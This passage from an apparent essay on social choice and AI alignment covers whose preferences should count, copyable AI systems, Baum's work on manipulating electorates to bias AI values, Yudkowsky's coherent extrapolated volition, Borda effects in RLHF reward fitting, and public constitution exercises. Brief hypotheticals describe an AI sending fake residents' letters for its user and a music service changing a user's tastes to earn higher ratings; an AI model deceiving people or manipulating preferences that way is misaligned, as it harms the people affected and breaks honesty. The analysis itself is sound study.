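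Future people's preferences may also depend on the decision. Suppose the town has to choose between draining a marsh for houses and leaving it alone. Children who grow up in the houses will be glad the town built them, but if the marsh is left alone, other children will grow up beside it and love it. Like the preference of Elster's labourer, who would come to prefer wherever he lived, the children's approval can't help the clerk choose.

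She could count only people who will exist whatever the town does, but in the long run this would leave out nearly everyone who lives with the result. If she instead counted everyone who might exist, people who will never be born would have a claim against her. Baum describes an extreme version of this choice. Most people might prefer to stay human and not let technology turn their descendants into "posthumans". If only humans had standing, this preference might mean that posthumans never exist, but if posthumans also had standing, their desire to exist would count against it.

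Bowman reports that Arrhenius has explored giving each future person a "guardian angel" who votes in that person's interests. Arrhenius found that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, which prefers a thousand people with a welfare of 1 each to ten people with 80 each. Anyone who accepts one of these versions as a rule about who should vote would then also be committed to a theory of how many people there should be.

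The clerk would have a stronger case with the groundwater. Whoever lives in the town in two hundred years will need something to drink, and she can count that need without knowing their names or tastes. This makes her standard partly objective, like the one Scanlon used for the man who wanted a monument more than food.

### Beings that can be copied

Even if an AI system had both interests and views, counting it would be a problem because software is easy to copy. Suppose the clerk has admitted Eve, so the workshop leads the garden by 12 points to 10, and Ann owns an AI system that prefers the garden with a strength of 1. If the clerk gives such systems standing, Ann can run three copies on three computers, and the garden wins by 13 to 12.

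Baum fears that AI systems could outweigh every biological population in this way, but he also sees a problem with excluding them for that reason. In South Africa, a white minority kept the vote from a Black majority, and "there are too many of them" is a bad reason to deny anyone a vote. A better reason to exclude AI systems would be that they have no interests, if that is true.

The clerk might count identical copies as one. If we are counting views, this seems fair to Ann's opponents, since two more copies add no new opinion. But if each copy could suffer, switching off a thousand copies in pain would matter more than switching off one. A preference utilitarian finds it hard to treat the copies' views and interests differently, because on her theory each copy benefits from getting what it wants. The copies might also stop agreeing after a year of different experiences.

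A social choice could instead give each kind of being a fixed share of the total, as each American state has two senators. Ann would then gain nothing by making copies, but every new copy would reduce the weight of the existing ones. Weighting beings by their mental sophistication would let humans count for more than bacteria, but by the same argument a machine more sophisticated than humans should count for more than a human. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would avoid the question by not building machines that deserve standing, although Baum points out that this could mean giving up some of the most useful machines.

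### Changing the electorate to change the result

Ann's copies are one instance of a wider problem. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes how people could change whose values are counted in order to bias AI systems that are meant to follow the combined values of society. The systems' designers might give standing only to people who agree with them. Others could change the population without changing the rules about who has standing.

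The most extreme method is to kill people before the count. If someone killed Ann, the garden would have no support under a rule that counts only living people. Baum notes that the rule itself gives no reason to object, because a dead person has no standing and everyone else has been counted correctly. The objection has to come from a law or a moral theory that doesn't depend on the count. A preference utilitarian can object because she can count Ann's desires when she judges the killing itself, but a machine that only surveyed the survivors would miss that objection. In the worst case Baum imagines, one country builds a powerful AI system to follow the values of everyone alive, and a rival with a stronger army kills that country's people so that the system will follow the rival's values.

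Past killings raise the same problem. Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the population of the Americas if colonists had not killed so many of them, and Baum says they tend to place more value on nature and future generations. A procedure that counts only the people alive today therefore gives the killers' descendants more influence. The town could prevent anyone from gaining influence through new killings by fixing its list of voters on a certain date, but this would not correct for earlier killings and would leave out everyone born later.

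Other methods are less violent. The Ku Klux Klan used threats to keep Black Americans from voting. Employers can refuse workers time off on election day, and campaigners can tell their opponents' supporters the wrong date. Governments have encouraged births in one group or forcibly sterilised members of another. Someone could also change the values of one AI system and then copy it a million times.

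The campaign for women's suffrage changed the electorate, and Baum counts it as a good manipulation because it gave standing to people who should have had it. To tell good changes from bad ones, we need a standard that doesn't come from the group's combined values, since those depend on who is in the group. Baum suggests one option is to follow people's values only where this doesn't greatly reduce total welfare, but someone would still have to decide whose welfare goes into that total.

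Ben could have used a milder method and encouraged Eve to write because he knew what she wanted. The clerk decides that Eve should count because the choice affects her, but then she has to ask everybody else in the next town whom it might affect. She advertises there for a month and hears from nobody else. She adds Eve's 5 points, and the workshop wins by 12 to 10. A single neighbour who wanted the garden with a strength of 3 would have put the garden back in front, by 13 points to 12.

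## AI systems built to serve many people's preferences

An AI system that answers questions for millions of people can't hold an inquiry into whose preferences to count before each answer, as the clerk did for a month over a single plot of land. Its designers have to decide in advance whose preferences it will serve and how it will combine them.

In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also considers everyone else it affects. Suppose Ann tells an AI system to win the garden for her, and it sends the clerk letters from residents who don't exist. The system may be directly aligned with Ann without being socially aligned with the town. Social alignment is harder to define because a group of people has no single set of goals.

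### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early proposal for social alignment and one of the most ambitious, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal people should give a machine far more powerful than themselves. He answered that it should act on what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together.

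Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is to have box B. So far this is the same correction the clerk made when she told Cal about the lathe.

The other conditions go further. Suppose Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and if his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The condition about growing up together also requires the machine to predict how people would influence one another, since nobody's values develop in isolation.

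Yudkowsky's proposed machine would have to extrapolate the volition of everyone alive from models of their minds. He expected the results to be untidy in several ways. What he called "spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. "Muddle" is how far those wishes contradict one another, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wishes to the person as she is now.

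The machine would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, which depends on the strength and clarity of the wishes as well as how many people share them. A strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel out a weak, muddled wish of 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to require more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent one. Suppose it extrapolates us so far that our future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand now. It shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, though it might stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should shut down safely.

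Yudkowsky had some reason to expect agreement, since many disputes rest on factual mistakes that the extrapolation would remove. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, because enemies want opposite things. The wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who wanted good things for everyone, would instead add up. But people who wish everyone well can still disagree about what is good for people. Olga and Neil could each want the other to flourish but disagree about whether a banker's life or an academic's is better.

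The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: human values might not converge, and such a machine would be very difficult to build. The proposal also faces doubts about whether any idealised adviser could compare every possible life from one point of view.

Yudkowsky revised his account within two days of writing it because he decided he had confused a pleasant world to live in with a procedure for choosing one. Coherent extrapolated volition was meant to be only the first step, which the machine would use to determine what humanity would want to replace that step with. He now thought that requiring broad agreement at this stage might do harm by making the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

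### Why include everyone

Yudkowsky thought the programmers had no right to a larger say than anybody else. He tested this by imagining that members of al-Qaeda were building the machine and sincerely feared making a moral mistake. He would advise them not to write their present values into it, and they would give him the same advice. Neither side could persuade the other to accept a machine that extrapolated only its own members, but both might accept one that extrapolated everyone. Like Critch and Russell, he hoped that people who expected to be included would have less reason to fight over who built the system.

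He also wanted to leave room for moral progress. In 1800, many people regarded slavery as normal. A machine that enforced its programmers' favourite principles for ever would preserve whatever mistakes they hadn't noticed.

The designer of such a system still decides who counts and how, as Yudkowsky admits: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He would begin with the humans alive at the time and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. If they said no, the chimpanzees would have had no say in the decision that excluded them. Baum's point that a group can't settle its own membership applies to extrapolated wishes as much as to votes.

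Yudkowsky himself raises a more disturbing case, in which only 20 per cent of people turn out to be kind once the machine has extrapolated their wishes. The other 80 per cent might adopt a rule that lets anyone do as they like with their own computers, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. Because the victims wouldn't exist until later, the machine wouldn't have counted them, and the rule would harm the people it had counted only by distressing the kind minority.

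He thought this was a real possibility but wouldn't add a ban to the machine's first instructions, because the ban might also rule out something better than he could foresee. Instead, he considered appointing a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the machine, but couldn't change what it did. This might save the victims if the judge cared about them.

When someone objected that certain rights shouldn't depend on a majority, Yudkowsky answered that a machine could learn of such rights only from people who believed in them. That is also true of the belief that every human being should count, yet he was willing to build that belief into the machine without first asking humanity. If a cautious designer may do this, it isn't clear why she may not also build in a right not to be tortured. She could be wrong about either, but leaving out the right may be a more dangerous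 mistake than including it.

### How training adds up ratings

The companies that build today's language models often ask people to compare answers, and they don't extrapolate anyone's volition. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores each answer, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

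Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, examine what this method does when raters disagree. The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer *y* to answer *z* is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))),

where r(*y*) and r(*z*) are the scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If *y*'s score is higher by 1, it is about 73 per cent. The model treats raters as if they all perceived the same underlying quality and sometimes made mistakes. If they actually want different things, the fitting combines their preferences into one ranking, whether or not the developers intended it to.

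That ranking turns out to be Borda's. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Given unlimited comparisons, and a reward model free to give each answer any score, the answers with higher Borda scores always get higher rewards. The idea of the proof is as follows:

1. The fitting process adjusts the rewards until no small change to any of them would improve the model's predictions.
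2. At that point, the average rate at which the model predicts an answer will win equals the average rate at which it really wins, which is its Borda score.
3. If one answer has a higher reward than another, the model predicts that it will win more often on average.
4. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while the other 45 per cent prefer B to C and C to A. Raters compare each pair equally often. The table shows how often each answer wins and the resulting rewards, with A's set at 0.

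| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

B gets the highest reward, though a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. The fitted model predicts that 63 per cent of raters would prefer B to A, when only 45 per cent do. Each answer has only one score, so B's has to reflect the large majority that prefers it to C as well as the smaller majority that prefers A to it. If the developers had never included C, A's reward would have been about 0.2 higher than B's. Including C therefore reverses the order of A and B without any rater changing their mind about the two, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

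B may still be the right answer. Nobody ranks B last, while 45 per cent of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda's method favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers with stronger but narrower support. Critics complain that it therefore favours bland answers.

Which answer is better for people depends on how much they care, which their rankings don't show. The next table gives two sets of utilities, on a common scale, that would each produce the rankings above.

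| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: the 55% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| First case: the 45% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| First case: average | 5.5 | 9.45 | 2.25 |
| Second case: the 55% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Second case: the 45% | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Second case: average | 9.1 | 5.05 | 4.05 |

B is much better on average in the first case, and A is much better in the second. A developer who saw only which answers raters chose couldn't tell the two cases apart.

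The next stage of training can turn a modest difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. In the standard method, the language model's chance of giving an answer changes in proportion to e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is a number that the developers set higher to optimise harder. If the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, and β is 10, it will end up giving B about 200 times as often, so A, the majority's favourite, nearly disappears.

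Many developers also simplify the ratings before fitting the rewards. For each pair of answers, they keep only the majority's verdict and treat the dissenting votes as noise. This ranks the answers by how many rivals they beat, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning would make A, the majority's favourite, win over the compromise.

### Near-duplicates and lost welfare

C might be just B with a spelling mistake. Everyone who prefers B to A would also prefer C to A, and everyone would rank C just below B. The developers would have made B win by adding a slightly worse copy of it.

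Copies can also help a rival. Suppose the developers add eight rewordings of A, and the raters split evenly between any two versions of it. Each version of A now wins 51 per cent of its comparisons on average and B wins 50.5 per cent, so A is ahead again. Language models often produce the same answer in many wordings, so the number of copies may depend more on how the developers sampled answers than on what anyone prefers.

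Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives each answer less weight if there are many similar ones. The nine versions of A would then share roughly the weight that A had by itself. But somebody has to choose a measure of similarity, and the remedy's guarantee holds only if people's preferences change gradually as the wording changes, so it might not help with a spelling mistake that every rater notices.

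A reward model can contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose a model can score answers only by their length, and every rater prefers a 110-word answer to a 100-word one, the 100-word answer to a 210-word one, and the 210-word answer to a 200-word one. The raters choose the shorter answer in four of the six possible comparisons, and those four have the largest differences in length. The model therefore learns to score shorter answers higher, and it ranks the 100-word answer above the 110-word one that every rater prefers. Real reward models use far more information, but they also have to score every answer with the same limited set of parameters. Researchers have proved that this kind of failure can occur with a wide range of fitting methods.

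Other results concern how much welfare a system can lose because it learns only from comparisons. Suppose each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and the gap between two utilities, multiplied by a number η, determines how reliably she picks the answer she prefers. If η is 100, someone who prefers an answer by only 0.05 will pick it more than 99 per cent of the time, so her choices look almost the same as those of someone who prefers it by 1.

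When η is large, an unrestrained system trained on fitted rewards may, in the worst case, deliver only about 1/η of the welfare of the best answer, or even less. No rule that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee more than about 2/η. If η is 100, these figures are roughly 1 and 2 per cent. They apply to the least favourable preferences that fit the data, so a typical loss could be far smaller.

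A maximal lottery, which picks answers at random, achieves the better guarantee. It sets the probabilities so that, on average, raters wouldn't prefer the answers of any other lottery. For the residents' original cycle of garden, workshop and playground, each option would have a one-in-three chance. With A, B and C, the lottery always picks A, because majorities prefer A to each of the others. This would be a bad result in the first case in the table of utilities, where B is nearly twice as good, so the method with the best worst-case guarantee isn't best for every set of preferences.

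Asking people for a little more information may help more than improving the rule that combines their preferences. Suppose one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first answer. A single comparison from each person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, but under certain assumptions two comparisons from each person can. How long raters take to choose may also give some information about how strongly they feel.

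A company could avoid part of the problem by giving people different systems according to their preferences, so that nobody has to compromise. This works well for matters such as tone, but it doesn't help when the answer affects someone other than the user. Halpern and colleagues note that tailoring a system to each person could also narrow what they hear and reinforce what they already think.

### What the ratings are about

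So far we have treated a rater's choice as a sign of what would be good for her. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that this misdescribes the data. Developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful. A rater who judges a polite refusal the better reply to a stranger's request for poison isn't reporting what would make her own life better.

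Preferences about one's own welfare differ from preferences about what is best all things considered, and both differ from whatever a training method records. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up their answers might fairly measure the pleasure they would get, but it wouldn't show whether the chatbot ought to copy the stories. Adler similarly said that which preferences to filter out depends on what the total is for.

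Counting every rater equally can also be a poor way to find out what is harmful. If most raters don't recognise an antisemitic trope, a system trained on their judgements may repeat it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm would affect, partly because those people tend to know more about it. For the copied stories, they consider giving authors a veto, which Scanlon's contractualism might justify.

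One proposal is that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those norms. A tool that plans grocery orders needs only a few, while the norms for a general assistant would be more demanding. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, leaves hard choices to her, and refuses to help her harm other people. It still has to learn her preferences, but the norms determine what it does with them. On this view, ratings are evidence about whether an answer meets a norm, and developers who ask raters about harmlessness are already training their systems to follow norms, although they say they are matching preferences.

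Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue against building one powerful system to maximise the sum of everyone's preferences, an approach some AI researchers have defended with Harsanyi's theorem. People may have no settled preference between some options, and comparing different people's utilities requires a moral justification that the theorem doesn't supply. The system would need an impossible amount of information and computation. No company or government that could build it would have an incentive to make it impartial, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer many systems with different purposes, each following norms that the people concerned have agreed on.

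The point about ratings seems right, and it affects which raters a developer should ask and what she should do when they disagree. The practical objections are also strong, but they count mainly against a single system that plans for everybody. A utilitarian could accept them and support many limited systems because she expects people to be better off that way.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

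Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, reaches a similar position by asking what a system should be aligned with. A system can follow instructions too literally, as happened when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. The preferences people reveal in their behaviour may harm them, be hostile to others, or have adapted to deprivation. Correcting those preferences for mistakes would not be enough, because a well-informed person could still want something cruel.

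Gabriel is more sympathetic to aligning AI with people's objective interests, because there is wide agreement that health, education and friendship are good for people. But a list of interests doesn't settle what a system should do when those interests conflict, or whether future people and animals have a claim. He concludes that a system needs moral principles, which can combine a person's wishes and interests with limits on what anyone may do to others.

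Gabriel doesn't think designers should look for the true moral theory and program it into a machine. Even if they found it, they couldn't expect to convince everyone, since reasonable people disagree about how to live, and so they would be imposing their values on the rest. He therefore looks for principles that people could regard as fair despite their disagreements, and considers several ways to find them.

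One approach is to start from what people already agree on for different reasons, as many do about human rights. Some people think life is sacred and others think rights promote welfare, but both can oppose torture. However, the rights with the widest support, such as the right not to be attacked, give an AI system little guidance about most of what it does. Rights to health care or education would give it more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

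Published codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. Gabriel describes a review that found growing agreement across 84 documents on five principles, including fairness and transparency. But the meaning of those principles varied between documents. Private companies produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation.

Another approach uses Rawls's veil of ignorance. People who didn't know their own beliefs or place in society would probably want AI systems to be safe and to remain under some human control. Gabriel suggests, more tentatively, that they might insist that AI benefit the world's worst-off people. Whether they would may depend on how cautious they are, as in the earlier choice between principles A and E.

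People could also discuss and vote on the principles. This might give a system legitimacy, because people would have actually endorsed its principles instead of merely having reason to. Gabriel acknowledges that they would first have to decide who votes and how to count the votes, and would then face the paradoxes of social choice again. He thinks public debate could still help people compare imperfect proposals.

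### The case for adding up anyway

A defender of aggregation can accept nearly all of this and point out that agreeing on norms doesn't remove the need to combine people's views. If everybody must consent, anyone can block a change. If consent doesn't have to be unanimous, somebody has to choose a rule for when support is sufficient. Halpern and colleagues note that the same problem arises for "constitutional" training, in which developers give a system written principles to follow. The principles themselves come from combining different people's views, and somebody must still use judgement when the principles conflict.

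Knowing how strongly people feel may also make agreement easier. Suppose 1,000 readers would each pay up to 1 dollar for a chatbot's copy of a story, and its author would lose 50 dollars. Adding up these amounts favours copying, but the author would block it if given a veto. If each reader pays the author 10 cents, the author receives 100 dollars and everyone is better off than under the veto. People who recorded only that the author objected could miss this solution.

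A utilitarian might add that people's preferences themselves justify a copyright veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this, saying that the veto could be a policy everyone would prefer on reflection, once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. Hare defended firm moral rules in much the same way.

This reply shows convincingly that aggregation is hard to avoid, but it is less convincing as a defence of adding up welfare, because there are many other ways to combine people's views. A group that votes for a rule against torture has aggregated its members' opinions, but the rule can forbid torture even when torture would satisfy more preferences. Anyone the rule protects can also cite it later without first showing that another count would favour them.

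The defender can say that the group might have voted the other way. That is Yudkowsky's problem with the kind 20 per cent, and neither side has a complete answer to it. A contractualist would say that the victims could reasonably reject a rule permitting torture, however many people voted for it. But then the rule depends on a moral judgement about what is reasonable, which no survey of preferences could supply.

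### Systems that change what people want

Both sides have assumed that people's preferences stay the same while the system serves them. Suppose Fay uses a music service that learns from her ratings. She loves the cello, but good new recordings are scarce, so she rates an average evening at 6. If the service spends a year steering her towards simple songs that it can supply without limit, she will rate an average evening at 9 by the end. A system designed to earn high ratings over several years would therefore do better by changing her taste, even if nobody at the company intended this. It would be following the summative rule, as the council did when it replaced Fay's love of music with a love of television.

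Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider aligning a system with a person's informed preferences. As with Elster's labourer, this works if her preferences changed because she learned something, but not if they changed because she drifted into a new habit or got used to a bad situation.

The designers could tell the service to follow what Fay wants now. But if she asks for one easy song each evening without considering how a year of them will affect her, the service might change her taste just by doing as she asks. The designers could instead add up what she wants at different times, but then they would have to decide how much weight the later Fay deserves. The service could increase that weight by changing her taste early.

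A better approach would distinguish legitimate influences on preferences from illegitimate ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite other work by Carroll and co-authors, who found no obvious way to do this. Good teachers and good advertisements both change what people want, for example. The ideal of a good assistant offers some guidance, because such an assistant lets a person's values grow through exploration and reflection and doesn't manipulate her. But we would still have to say what counts as manipulation.

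The company could deal with the clearest cases through a more limited rule that keeps its system from gaining anything from a change in a user's tastes. For example, it could judge each evening by what the user said she wanted before the service began to influence her. This removes the incentive to change her tastes, but it has the same drawback as the clerk's rule of always consulting Fay's oldest form. If Fay discovers opera by herself, the service will still treat her as someone who wants the cello.

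Yudkowsky noticed a related problem in his own proposal. The machine has to predict what people will come to want, but its actions will be one of the main influences on that. If its predictions and actions depend on each other, it may have no fixed point from which to begin. He was still working on this problem when he published the essay.

A system that serves millions of people can also reduce disagreement by making them more alike. Halpern and colleagues report that training language models to pursue high rewards tends to make their answers less varied and to amplify majority views. If people then form their opinions partly by reading those answers, the next round of ratings may show more agreement than it otherwise would have. A developer who took this agreement as evidence that her system matched public opinion would be partly mistaken, because the system would have helped produce it.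 Baum worried about people deliberately changing a population's values to influence an AI system, but a system could also change those values without anyone planning it.

### Asking the public

Some AI companies have begun to ask the public which principles their systems should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang and colleagues, describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers favoured rules that had support across groups with different opinions, and trained a language model on the result. The model showed less social bias than a comparison model trained on Anthropic's own principles, and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

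OpenAI published a similar exercise, *Collective alignment*, in August 2025. It surveyed more than 1,000 people from around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out rules for the models. Most of the views matched the document, and OpenAI changed some of its rules where they didn't.

These exercises avoid one of the mistakes that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, because they ask people what a system should do, not just which answer they like. They also come closer than ordinary ratings to what Gabriel wanted, since people can see a principle before they endorse it. But the companies still chose whom to ask, how to combine the replies and which changes to accept. Requiring support from every opinion group protects minorities better than a simple majority vote, but only if the minority is large enough for the organisers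 to recognise as a group.

A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would have about 10 members in a representative sample of 1,000. If a proposed rule would harm them and nobody else, even unanimous opposition from those 10 would barely change the overall result. The organisers would have to look at who was objecting and why, or recruit more people whom the rule would affect.
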